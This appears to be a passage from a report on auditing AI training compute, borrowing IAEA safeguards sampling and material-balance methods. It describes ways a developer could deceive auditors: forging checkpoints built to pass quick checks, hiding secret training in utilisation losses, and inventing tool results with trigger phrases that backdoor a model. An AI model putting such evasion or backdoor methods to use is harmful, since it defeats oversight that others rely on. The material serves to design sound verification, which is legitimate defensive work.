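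Developers also have their own reason to use such methods. The part of the system that writes responses and the part that trains on them often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and this mismatch can ruin a training run. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, training collapsed with the standard software but stayed stable with theirs. An audit could therefore build on software that some developers may want anyway.

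The exact match holds only if the auditor uses the same kind of chip and software build as the developer and divides the model among chips in the same way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) relaxes the last condition with routines that give identical results whether each layer is split over few chips or many, which could help an auditor with a smaller cluster than the developer's.

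If responses no longer depend on their batch, the auditor need not repeat a whole segment of reinforcement learning. The developer would commit the responses and their scores along with the checkpoints. The auditor could then recompute the weight changes from the recorded responses and regenerate only a few responses chosen at random. If the developer had made up half the responses in a step, regenerating five would expose at least one fake 97 percent of the time. As with the draw of segments, the random seeds would have to come from a value the developer cannot choose.

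### Outside tools and scores

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models that search the web, run programs or operate other software. A search engine may return different results when an auditor repeats a query a year later. The developer can address this by recording and committing to everything the tools returned. During a replay, the auditor feeds the recorded results to the model at the same points and checks whether it writes the same text in between.

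A replay of this kind can't show that the tool results are genuine. Inventing them does little to help a developer free up computing for another model, because the text between the results must still be what the committed weights would produce, and the developer has to run the model to get that text. Invented results are more useful for tampering with the model. A developer could make up web pages that contain a trigger phrase and reward the model for obeying it, and every replay would still match.

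Scores raise the same problem to different degrees. If a program marks mathematics answers or tests computer code, the auditor can run it again. If another model gives the scores, the developer has to commit that model's weights as well. If people gave the scores, the auditor has only the record of them.

Segments with missing tool records cannot serve as items, and they weaken the whole plan. Suppose the developer has no tool records for ten of the 500 reinforcement-learning segments, and those ten together hold 40 units. It could fabricate all ten without risk and would then need to fabricate only 70 units elsewhere to reach the goal quantity. The chance of detection would fall from 95 to 85 percent. If 28 segments lacked records, they would hold 112 units, which is more than the goal quantity. The developer could then do all its cheating in those segments, and replaying all the remaining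 segments in the run would not reveal it.

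## Partial falsification and more exact measurements on fewer items

The sample of 470 feed containers at the uranium fuel plant protects against an operator who empties 75 of them. The operator could instead get the same 1,500 kilograms by taking a fifth of the uranium from each of 375 containers. The sample would include about 15 of these, but an inspector who only tips each container to feel whether it is roughly the right weight would pass them all. Tipping more containers would not help, so inspectors need a more exact measurement. They need it on far fewer containers, because the operator has tampered with so many.

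### Three sizes of defect

The IAEA's 2022 glossary classifies defects by how much of an item's declared content is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of the content is missing; in a partial defect, some fraction remains; and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. The table shows how an operator could take 1,500 kilograms from the 12,000 feed containers in each way.

| Defect | Missing from each container | Containers falsified | Falsified containers in a sample of 470, on average |
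|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 20 kg (all) | 75 | 3 |
| Partial | 4 kg (20 percent) | 375 | 15 |
| Bias | 0.125 kg (0.6 percent) | 12,000 | 470 |

Even laboratory analysis may not detect the smallest losses from a single container, so inspectors combine the differences from many containers into one figure, the difference statistic D.

### How many exact measurements inspectors need

The IAEA's 1982 manual describes a quick test by a number, γ (gamma), which is the largest share of an item's content that can be missing without the test revealing it. For planning, the manual assumes that the test reveals every larger loss and no smaller one. It suggests a γ of 0.5 for tipping a container, because a person would notice if it held less than half of what the records say.

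An operator who knows γ will take just under that share from each container. Each one then yields about γx kilograms instead of x, so the operator has to tamper with M/(γx) containers to obtain the goal quantity. With this number of defects, the sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ N(1 − β^(γx/M))

This is the number of containers inspectors must measure with the more exact method. The manual calls the procedure variables sampling in the attributes mode. Inspectors measure a quantity, as in variables sampling, but use the result only to decide whether the item is defective.

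If the quick test at the uranium plant has a γ of 0.2, the operator must tamper with 375 containers. The formula gives 95.48, so inspectors need exact measurements on 96 containers instead of 470. When each container holds only a small part of the goal quantity, the number of exact measurements falls almost in proportion to γ.

The manual's other example is the stratum of 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. With a γ of 0.04, the formula gives 2.02, so inspectors measure three containers exactly instead of 48. The operator could not obtain 8 kilograms from this stratum by taking 4 percent from each container, because that would require 533 containers. Taking 4 percent from all 360 would yield only 5.4 kilograms. The three measurements are still useful because the operator could take the other 2.6 kilograms from elsewhere. The manual also recommends about three exact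 measurements per stratum as a working minimum, because a single comparison gives little information.

When the quick test produces a reading, inspectors can calculate γ from the test's error. The manual sets γ at four standard deviations of the difference between the operator's value and the inspector's, expressed as a share of the item's content. (The standard deviation measures how widely honest results usually scatter.) A standard deviation of 5 percent gives a γ of 0.2. The rule is deliberately cautious, because inspectors plan as if the test never reveals a loss below 20 percent, although it would quite often reveal one somewhat below that.

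The manual advises inspectors who are unsure of γ to choose a value that is too high, which only adds some exact measurements. A value that is too low reduces the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors at the uranium plant plan for a γ of 0.2, but the operator can take almost half of a container's uranium without the quick test revealing it. The operator then needs to tamper with only about 150 containers, and the chance that the 96 exact measurements include one of them is 70 percent instead of 95 percent.

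### Instruments for each level

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency uses more than 100 systems to measure nuclear material without altering it. To find gross defects, inspectors count the items and check that they emit the right kind of radiation. A hand-held gamma-ray detector is often enough for this check.

To detect partial defects, inspectors weigh items and measure their radiation more carefully. They need the radiation measurement because a scale cannot distinguish enriched uranium from the same weight of natural uranium. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and their intensity shows how enriched the uranium is. This works only if the material is thick enough that adding more would not change the reading, which for uranium dioxide powder means about 2.75 centimetres. The reading therefore covers only the outer layer of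 a drum, and an operator could hide something else in the middle.

Neutrons pass through dense material more easily than gamma rays do, so inspectors use them to measure the whole contents of a plutonium container. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. The inspector puts the container inside a ring of detectors, and the electronics count neutrons that arrive within about 64 millionths of a second of each other and subtract those that coincide by chance. The inspector then calculates the mass of plutonium from this count and the mix of isotopes, which is usually known from a gamma-ray measurement. For pure material, the result is accurate to about 1 percent. Uranium-235 seldom splits by itself, so inspectors use an outside neutron source to make it split.

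To find bias defects, inspectors weigh the container, take a small sample of the material and send it for chemical analysis, mostly to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. The laboratory can determine the uranium content of a sample to within 0.05 percent. The result is useful only if the sample represents the whole container, and the sampling error can be larger than the laboratory's measurement error. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives the usual uncertainty as 0.1 to 1 percent for chemical analyses and 1 to 10 percent for measurements that leave the material intact. Laboratory analyses are also much rarer. In 2009 the IAEA carried out 1,983 inspections and analysed 539 samples, about one sample for every four inspections.

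### One plan for three instruments

In what the IAEA's glossary calls a nested plan, inspectors draw one sample and divide it among two or three methods, using the most exact as little as possible. At the uranium plant, they would draw 470 containers, measure 96 exactly and give the other 374 the quick test.

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works out plans of this kind for fuel that has been in a reactor. Power stations store this fuel under water in assemblies, which are bundles of dozens or hundreds of rods. The fuel's radiation makes the water glow with what is called Cerenkov light, and inspectors can look for this glow from above without moving the fuel. For a closer check, the operator lifts an assembly into a ring-shaped gamma-ray scanner, which can detect a single missing rod.

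| Instrument | Smallest loss it reveals | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held Cerenkov viewer | All the rods | 3 seconds |
| Digital Cerenkov viewer | 30 percent of the rods | 1 minute |
| Gamma-ray scanner | One rod | 7 minutes |

The times are for an experienced inspector, and the thresholds come from field trials on many kinds of fuel.

In one example from Krieger and colleagues, a pond holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 rods and 2 kilograms of plutonium. An operator who wants 8 kilograms can take all the rods from four assemblies. The hand-held viewer would miss 95 rods taken from each of five assemblies, and both it and the digital viewer would miss 28 rods taken from each of 14. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors need to check 1,094 assemblies, at least 922 of them with the digital viewer or the scanner and at least 379 with the scanner. The best plan is therefore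 172 checks with the hand-held viewer, 543 with the digital viewer and 379 with the scanner. It would take 53 hours of measuring, 44 of them with the scanner, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. A plan with a 50 percent chance of detection takes 17 hours.

Inspectors cannot replace the slow measurements with more of the quick ones. If a pond held 2,000 assemblies with 4 kilograms of plutonium each, and inspectors scanned 20 and looked at the rest with the hand-held viewer, they would have about a 3 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. The operator could take all but one rod from each of three assemblies, and the viewer would reveal nothing. To reach 90 percent with these two instruments, inspectors would have to scan 1,072 assemblies. With the digital viewer in place of the hand-held one, they would have to scan only 560, and the measuring time would fall from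 about 125 hours to 79. An instrument with an intermediate threshold helps because it forces the operator to spread the theft over more assemblies.

These plans assume that the operator takes the same number of rods from every assembly he tampers with. Krieger and colleagues tried one mixed strategy, in which the operator takes 4 rods from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another ten. Inspectors with a plan designed for 50 percent detection would catch this operator with a probability of 91 percent. The paper gives a lower figure, 85 percent, if inspectors draw the assemblies for the digital viewer first, but the order of two random draws should make no difference. The lower figure leaves out the chance of scanning one of the ten assemblies with 30 missing rods.

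They left open whether some other mixture could help the operator. If every instrument has a sharp threshold, the proof for several strata can be adapted to show that none could. Under the formula for γ, an item missing a share f of its content goes undetected with a probability of at most β^(fx/M), whichever instrument would reveal the loss. Multiplying these probabilities for all the falsified items shows that a total loss of M or more goes undetected with a probability of at most β. Rounding can weaken this guarantee slightly. In an example with two classes of fuel, plans each designed for 90 percent detection gave only 88 percent when the operator took 2 kilograms from one class and 6 from the other.

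### When the threshold is not sharp

Real measurements have no sharp threshold. A loss just above γ sometimes escapes, and a loss well below it sometimes shows up.

Lu and colleagues build this into the plan. For each share the operator might take, they calculate how likely the quick test is to reveal the loss and how many exact measurements inspectors would still need. The largest number of measurements becomes the sample size for the exact method. If that method also misses small losses, inspectors repeat the calculation for a third, more sensitive method.

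Suppose the quick test at the uranium plant has a standard deviation of 5 percent, and inspectors count a container as defective when the reading is more than 20 percent too low. The test detects a 20 percent loss half the time and a 10 percent loss 2.3 percent of the time. The operator's best strategy is to take about 10 percent from each of 750 containers. Against this strategy, inspectors need 38 exact measurements and 432 quick tests, instead of 96 and 374. They would use the quick test on about 27 of the falsified containers. Each of those tests would probably miss the loss, but together they contribute about a fifth of the expected detections.

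Sanborn made the same general point about the IAEA's method in 1981, showing that better approximations of the detection probability allow fewer exact measurements and are still conservative. Jaech's *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode* also discusses the manual's formula for the exact sample.

The reduction from 96 to 38 depends on the quick test's errors being independent from one container to the next. A badly calibrated instrument that reads too high all day can miss the same loss in every container. Lu and colleagues assume shared errors in their basic method and treat independent errors as the less cautious case.

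### Quick checks on training segments

A training segment can also be partly false. A developer might compute the first half of the steps honestly and make up the final weights. Or it might train on only half of each declared batch, which would save nearly half the computing and move the weights in almost the same direction. For an auditor, γ is the share of a segment's computing that the developer can fabricate without a quick check detecting it.

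For a run of 10,000 segments and a goal of 1 percent, the auditor draws 296 segments. If the auditor has a quick check with a γ of 0.5, the developer must spread the fabrication over at least 200 segments instead of 100. The auditor then needs to replay only 149 of the 296 segments in full and run only the quick check on the other 147.

This quick check is harder to specify. Comparing the fingerprints where segments join takes the least effort, but a completely fabricated segment can still join correctly to its neighbours, so this check has no useful γ.

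The auditor could also load a declared checkpoint, run the model on some of the declared data and compare the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, with the developer's records. This takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data, because the auditor does not have to work out how to change the weights. The check would expose a checkpoint filled with random numbers or an invented record of the loss. But late in training the loss may hardly change within one segment, so the check could miss a developer who copied the segment's starting weights, altered them slightly and presented them as the result of training it never did.

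A third possibility is to replay a few steps at the start of the segment and compare the resulting weights with a fingerprint the developer recorded at that point. If replay is exact, this would reveal a developer that used half batches throughout, but not one that computed the first steps properly and cheated later. To detect later cheating, the auditor has to choose the steps at random and needs a saved checkpoint close to each of them.

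Even a good quick check may cut the total time by less than it cuts the number of full replays, because loading checkpoints also takes time. In the earlier example of a 100-day run with a trillion-weight model, replaying all 296 segments takes 170 hours, more than half of it spent loading checkpoints. If a quick check needs only a tenth of the computing of a full replay but still requires loading the checkpoint, the combined plan takes 138 hours, or 19 percent less.

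### Fakes made to pass the quick check

These savings depend on the quick check revealing every segment in which the developer has fabricated more than γ. The same condition applies in a nuclear plant, where an operator can replace stolen material with something that gives a similar reading. Krieger and colleagues exclude from their analysis dummy rods that imitate the signal of spent fuel. If an instrument registered such rods as spent fuel, its threshold from field trials would no longer hold.

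The problem is worse for an auditor of training runs. An operator who makes dummy fuel needs suitable material and may not be able to test the fake on the inspectors' instruments. A developer that knows the auditor's quick check can run it on a fabricated checkpoint and adjust the weights until the checkpoint passes, before committing anything. A little real training might be enough to give a fake the right loss. Statistics from the developer's own records are no more reliable, since Nguyen and colleagues found that fabricated ones can look genuine.

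If a completely fabricated segment can pass the quick check, only the full replays can detect it. The developer then needs to fabricate just 100 segments, and its chance of escaping detection rises from β to about β^γ. The table shows the effect for several values of γ that an auditor might have assumed, if each quick check takes a tenth of the computing of a full replay.

| Assumed γ | Full replays | Quick checks | Computing used, in segments | Detection probability if complete fakes pass the quick check |
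|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quick check | 296 | 0 | 296 | 95 percent |
| 0.5 | 149 | 147 | 164 | 78 percent |
| 0.2 | 60 | 236 | 84 | 45 percent |
| 0.1 | 30 | 266 | 57 | 26 percent |

The more sensitive the auditor believes the quick check to be, the more the plan depends on it. An auditor could estimate γ by paying a skilled team to build fakes, but a developer with more money or a better idea might still build fakes that the team could not. Until there is strong evidence that a quick check resists deliberate forgery, the safer plan is to replay all 296 segments in full and use quick checks on additional segments, where they could still catch a careless developer.

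Replaying randomly chosen steps is the quick check that is hardest to cheat, because the developer can't prepare for it without computing nearly all the steps. But if the developer has saved a checkpoint before every step, the auditor can replay 300 single steps and doesn't need a layered plan. For the trillion-weight model, this would take about 100 hours, compared with 138 for the layered plan. Layered checks are therefore mainly useful when storing that many checkpoints is impractical, and then the auditor has to rely on the quick checks that are easiest to cheat.

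## Measurement error and the material balance

An operator can take too little from each container for any single measurement to reveal it. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a thousandth of the total is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. Measurements can easily be wrong by a thousandth, so inspectors can't treat every small shortfall as evidence of theft. They have to add up the measurements and judge whether the plant as a whole is short of material.

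### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes what the plant held at the start (B), adds what came in (I), subtracts what went out (O), and compares the result with what it measures in the plant at the end (E). The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = B + I − O − E

According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, MUF should be zero in a store of sealed containers, and any other value is a problem to investigate. In a plant that dissolves, mixes or grinds its material, MUF is almost never zero, because all four terms are sums of slightly wrong measurements. It can also be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

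The IAEA's 1982 manual distinguishes this observed MUF from the true MUF, the figure that perfect measurements would give. Besides stolen material, even the true MUF can include material stuck inside the equipment, material lost in unmeasured waste, and clerical errors.

The standard deviation of the observed MUF, σ_MUF, shows how far ordinary measurement errors usually push it from the true value. One of the manual's examples is a small reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. In one period it takes in 400 kilograms of plutonium and sends out 396 kilograms as product and 4 as waste. Nothing is missing, but σ_MUF is 2.6 kilograms, so measurement errors alone will push the observed MUF more than 2.6 kilograms from zero in about one such balance in three. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they have a 93 percent chance of detecting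 that 8 kilograms are missing.

The operator has to measure every term. If it calculates the waste by subtracting the product from the input, MUF is zero whatever has happened to the plutonium.

### Errors that average out and errors that add up

A random error changes with every measurement, while a systematic error affects a whole series of measurements in the same way, as with a badly calibrated scale. For n items, with a random error of standard deviation σ_r on each and a shared systematic error of standard deviation σ_s, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

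σ² = nσ_r² + n²σ_s²

The manual shows the effect with 19 cylinders of uranium weighed over four days. A single weighing has a random error of 1.6 pounds, an error of 1.2 pounds shared by all the weighings on the same day, and a scale error of 0.6 pounds shared by all 19. The random errors partly cancel and contribute 7 pounds to the error in the total weight. The scale error, the smallest of the three for a single cylinder, contributes 11.4 pounds. With 1,900 cylinders, the random errors would contribute 70 pounds and the scale error 1,140.

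Systematic errors therefore account for most of the variance in most balances. In the manual's other examples, they make up 82 percent of it at the small reprocessing plant and 92 percent at the uranium fuel plant.

Laboratories usually state a single combined uncertainty for a result, but the agency's accuracy targets gave random and systematic errors separately. When experts met in 2010 to revise the targets, some asked why. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the people who evaluate material balances replied that they need both figures to calculate the error of a sum.

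An operator can reduce a systematic error by recalibrating, because each calibration introduces a new error that may partly offset the earlier ones. Four independent calibrations, each covering a quarter of the material, halve the systematic error of the total.

### Taking material with and without changing the records

An operator who removes plutonium without changing the records increases MUF. The manual calls this "diversion into MUF", and the operator hopes inspectors will mistake the loss for measurement error. An operator who also overstates the remaining stock by the same amount keeps MUF at zero, but the declared values no longer match what inspectors measure.

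Inspectors look for this second kind of cheating with the difference statistic, D. They measure a sample of items in each stratum, calculate the average difference between the operator's values and their own, and scale it up to the whole stratum. They combine the strata with the same signs as in the MUF equation, so D shows how much the operator's wrong values have changed MUF. MUF−D is the inspectors' own estimate of how much material is missing.

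The table shows what each figure would be, without measurement error, if an operator took 8 kilograms.

| What the operator does | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 8 kg and leaves the records alone | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Takes 8 kg and overstates the stock by 8 kg | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Takes 8 kg and overstates the stock by 5 kg | 3 | −5 | 8 |

In the manual, MUF−D is the preferred single test because it responds to both methods and to any mixture of them. It can also be more precise than D, because the operator's measurement errors appear in both MUF and D and largely cancel.

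### Many small differences

Inspectors usually test each sampled item separately by comparing its declared and measured values. A D test, which is applied to each stratum, is better at revealing small losses from many items. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, investigated whether inspectors who used both tests could measure fewer items.

A made-up case shows why the second test helps. An operator has taken from each of 50 containers an amount equal to half the random error of a single measurement, and inspectors measure all 50. If they test the containers one by one, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for the whole set, they have a 22 percent chance of finding a defect. If they add up the 50 differences, the chance is 97 percent, because the total loss is 50 times the loss from one container while the random error of the total is only seven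 times that of one measurement.

This advantage nearly disappears when the measurements share a systematic error. If that error is half as large as the random error of one measurement, the D test detects the loss only 25 percent of the time. Inspectors who use both tests have two chances of a false alarm, so they need a stricter threshold for each.

### When more samples stop helping

Measuring more items reduces the random part of D but leaves the systematic part unchanged. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability, inspectors raise an alarm when D differs from zero by more than 1.645 standard deviations in the direction that suggests theft. Even with an unlimited number of measurements, the detection probability can't exceed

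Φ(M/σ_s − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value, and σ_s is now the systematic error of D.

The manual works this out for two plants. At the uranium fuel plant, σ_s is 296 kilograms of uranium and M is 1,500, about five times σ_s. At a plant that makes mixed oxide fuel, σ_s is 4.9 kilograms of plutonium and M is 8, only 1.6 times σ_s. The table applies the manual's method to both plants, including its cautious assumption that uneven falsification doubles the random error.

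| Items measured exactly | Detection probability, uranium plant | Detection probability, mixed oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 percent | 33 percent |
| 40 | 95 percent | 40 percent |
| 240 | 99.8 percent | 47 percent |
| No limit | 99.97 percent | 49 percent |

At the mixed oxide plant, the alarm threshold can't fall below 8.1 kilograms without causing more false alarms. When 8 kilograms are stolen, the measured loss averages just under that threshold, so inspectors can detect only about half of such thefts, however many containers they measure. Using MUF−D raises this limit to about 60 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require reducing the systematic errors with better calibration or independent instruments.

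This limit doesn't apply to attributes sampling, where inspectors can always find an empty drum by opening more drums.

### Estimating the errors

All of these probabilities depend on the sizes of the errors, which inspectors have to estimate. In *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, Burr and colleagues (2016) simulated cases where inspectors rely on a limited number of measurements from earlier inspections. The amount of data from both the earlier and the current inspections affected the estimated detection and false-alarm probabilities.

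A standard deviation estimated from ten measurements is typically wrong by about 24 percent. If inspectors set their threshold for 5 percent false alarms, underestimating the standard deviation by that much would raise the true rate to about 10 percent. Overestimating it by the same amount would lower the rate to about 2 percent, but inspectors would miss more thefts.

Systematic errors are harder to estimate than random ones. Weighing a thousand containers after a single calibration gives a thousand observations of the random error but only one of the calibration error. A new plant or method also has no history of paired measurements.

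A dishonest operator also benefits from bad instruments, because inspectors then have to allow for larger differences.

### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

A large commercial reprocessing plant handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's glossary lists an expected error of 1 percent for closing the material balance at a reprocessing plant. For a yearly balance, σ_MUF is therefore about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

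If inspectors accept a 5 percent false alarm rate, they raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds 132 kilograms. An operator who takes 8 kilograms has a 6 percent chance of causing an alarm, hardly more than the 5 percent chance for an honest operator. The loss would have to be 263 kilograms, or 3.29 standard deviations, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar result in 1990, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller calculated 246 kilograms for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that the IAEA once used this kind of figure as a relaxed goal for large plants but dropped the term from its revised criteria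 in 1991. He suggests that dropping it could have been a way to conceal how poorly the method performs.

He also argued that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for better detection. That might help at a small plant, but with a σ_MUF of 80 kilograms, inspectors would have to accept false alarms in 46 percent of balances where no material was missing to have an even chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms.

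The 1 percent figure may be out of date. The IAEA set it in the 1970s and has never revised it, and in 2022 the agency said it reflected what operators could achieve several decades ago. The fact that the figure has not changed since 1990 is therefore not evidence that measurements have hardly improved, though Lyman took it as perhaps the best indication of this.

The agency's current target values are much smaller. Before extracting the plutonium, a reprocessing plant measures the dissolved fuel in accountability tanks. In large new plants, volume measurements in a carefully calibrated tank can have a random error of 0.05 percent and a systematic error of 0.1 percent.

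Even that isn't enough to reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms. If one calibration covered the whole year's input, a systematic error of 0.1 percent would amount to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors would then have only a 26 percent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms were missing, even if every other measurement were perfect. In practice the operator also has to measure the plutonium in each litre, the product and the waste. Miller's figure is probably too high for a modern plant, but his conclusion about yearly balances still holds.

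### Closing the balance more often

As a remedy, Miller considered closing the balance every week. In a year of 50 working weeks, the plant would handle 160 kilograms a week, and a 1 percent error would be 1.6 kilograms. An operator who took 8 kilograms in one week would almost certainly cause an alarm. Even if inspectors raised the threshold to keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, they would still detect the theft 97 percent of the time.

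The operator can respond by taking 160 grams a week. Inspectors then have to add up all 50 balances. If the weekly errors are independent, the inspectors have a 17 percent chance of noticing the loss of 8 kilograms over the year. If the errors all come from the same calibration, the chance is 6 percent, as it was with a single yearly balance. The 1982 manual cites a proof that dividing the year into shorter periods can't raise the best achievable probability of detecting a loss over the whole year. Frequent balances help by letting inspectors notice a sudden loss sooner.

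Weekly balances are also hard to carry out. Lyman estimates that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy. They keep detailed records up to date and estimate the material still inside tanks and pipes. Errors in these estimates add to the weekly error, so the 1.6 kilograms above is an underestimate.

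### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

In 1988 a plant at Tokai in Japan began making mixed oxide fuel. Its operators soon noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled it. This material is called hold-up. The operators worked with Los Alamos on a system to measure it in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 percent.

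By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. Fifteen percent of that is more than 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it. The operator refused until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public that year. The operator then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, it announced that it had reduced MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

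The hold-up explained most of the missing plutonium, and Lyman reports no evidence of theft. But for years the inspectors could not tell whether the missing powder was stuck in gloveboxes or had left the building. More sampling of the containers on the operator's list would not have helped, because the missing material was not in them.

A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. Some months later, Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 to radioactive decay. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, or more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

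### The leak at THORP

A pipe supplying one of the two accountability tanks at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, leaked for months before the leak was discovered in 2005. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium (almost 24 significant quantities).

The first warning came in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, when the plant's safeguards department noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium shipped to the plant and the amount measured there. Confirming the leak took another month. Euratom, the European agency responsible for inspecting the plant, aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within one month. It had its own access to process data, but Lyman found no indication that it had noticed the leak any earlier.

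Four years before the leak at THORP, officials from Euratom and the plant's operator had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. After the leak, the operator explained in its review that the accounting system was designed to produce overall balances, not to track material in real time.

The accounts did reveal the leak before the safety instruments, several of which were faulty, but they were slow to do so, and the loss was very large. A theft of 8 kilograms would have left a much smaller discrepancy in the accounts than the leak of 190 kilograms did.

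### A balance for computing

AI training also has a balance that an auditor could try to close. Its subject is the computing capacity of the chips. Capacity can't be stored, so the balance has no stock at the beginning or end of the period. The unaccounted computing, U, is

U = C − T − L

C is the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed, T is the number in the declared work, and L is the capacity lost while chips wait for data, wait for one another or stand idle.

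An auditor can calculate C from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the period, and T from the design of the model and the amount of data. L is much harder to establish, and it can be larger than T. Developers describe L through utilisation, the share of C that goes into useful operations, which might be 40 percent for a large training run. A reprocessing plant with a comparable balance would lose more than half its plutonium in normal operation.

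An auditor must not calculate L from the declaration. If the developer divides its declared operations by the capacity, reports the result as its utilisation and treats the rest as lost, U is zero by definition. This is the same mistake as calculating a plant's waste by subtracting its product from its input.

### What three percentage points can hide

The following example rests on round numbers, all of them assumptions:

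- A developer has 100,000 chips, and all of them are assigned to one declared run for 90 days.
- Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit numbers.
- The developer declares a utilisation of 40 percent.
- The auditor's own estimate of utilisation has an uncertainty of three percentage points.

At full speed the chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in the 90 days, and the declared run accounts for 3.1 × 10^26, or about 40 percent. Three percent of that capacity is 2.3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the 2.1 × 10^25 that the research institute Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If the true utilisation were 43 percent, about 7,000 of the chips could spend the whole 90 days training a secret model with about as much computation as GPT-4.

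If the three percentage points are one standard deviation, the auditor faces the same problem as an inspector at a large reprocessing plant. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability, the chance of detecting 10^25 hidden operations, the EU's threshold, is 11 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require cutting the standard deviation of the utilisation estimate to about 0.4 percentage points. The amount that this error could hide also grows with the number of chips, and with a million chips, three percentage points would be 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

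The auditor could estimate utilisation by timing replayed segments. If the results scattered by five percentage points, the average of 300 replays would have a random error of only 0.3 points. But a difference between the auditor's computers and the developer's would affect all 300 timings in the same way. A developer with something to hide could also create such a difference deliberately, to make its declared run look inefficient, by giving the auditor a slower version of its training program that produced the same weights.

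A computing balance is easier to close than a nuclear one. Nobody has to stop the chips or clean out equipment, so an auditor could do it every day. If a developer stopped its declared run for a day to train something else, the declared progress for that day would fall to zero. To avoid this, it would have to divert a few percent of its computing each day instead. Daily balances would reveal that only if the auditor's error in estimating utilisation were small or changed from day to day.

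### Hidden computing and fabricated segments

A developer can free computing for a secret model in two ways, which correspond to the two ways of diverting plutonium. It can declare its main run honestly and pass off the capacity used by the secret work as normal losses, which is like diversion into MUF. Or it can fabricate segments of the declared run, so that T includes operations that never took place and the balance closes even though the chips were doing other work. To detect fabricated segments, the auditor has to replay segments, much as inspectors measure containers to calculate D.

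In the example, if 10^25 of the 3.1 × 10^26 declared operations are fabricated, an auditor who replays 92 segments has a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The balance test has an 11 percent chance of detecting the same amount of computing hidden among the losses. A developer that knows both figures will fabricate nothing and hide all its secret training in the losses. Replaying more segments would not help, since all of them would be genuine. The auditor would need direct evidence of what the chips had been doing, such as the memory fingerprints that Shavit wanted them to log.

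## Honest error when a training segment is replayed

When an auditor replays a segment, the developer's declared weights for the end of the segment correspond to the operator's figure for a drum, and the weights from the replay correspond to the inspector's. The tolerance, δ, has to allow for honest differences between the two without leaving much room to cheat.

### Why the same steps can give different weights

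Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of every operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result is −65,503, which the format cannot store, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

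A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which each result is a sum of many products. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each sum among thousands of parallel units and then combine the partial sums in an order that depends on the type of chip. Badash and colleagues describe a multiplication of two rows of four numbers that gives the right answer, 0.0020, on Nvidia's A100 but 0 on its L40S.

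Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some programs multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others use two operations and round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip. If the auditor uses fewer chips than the developer did, ordinary software may feed the model its training data in a different order.

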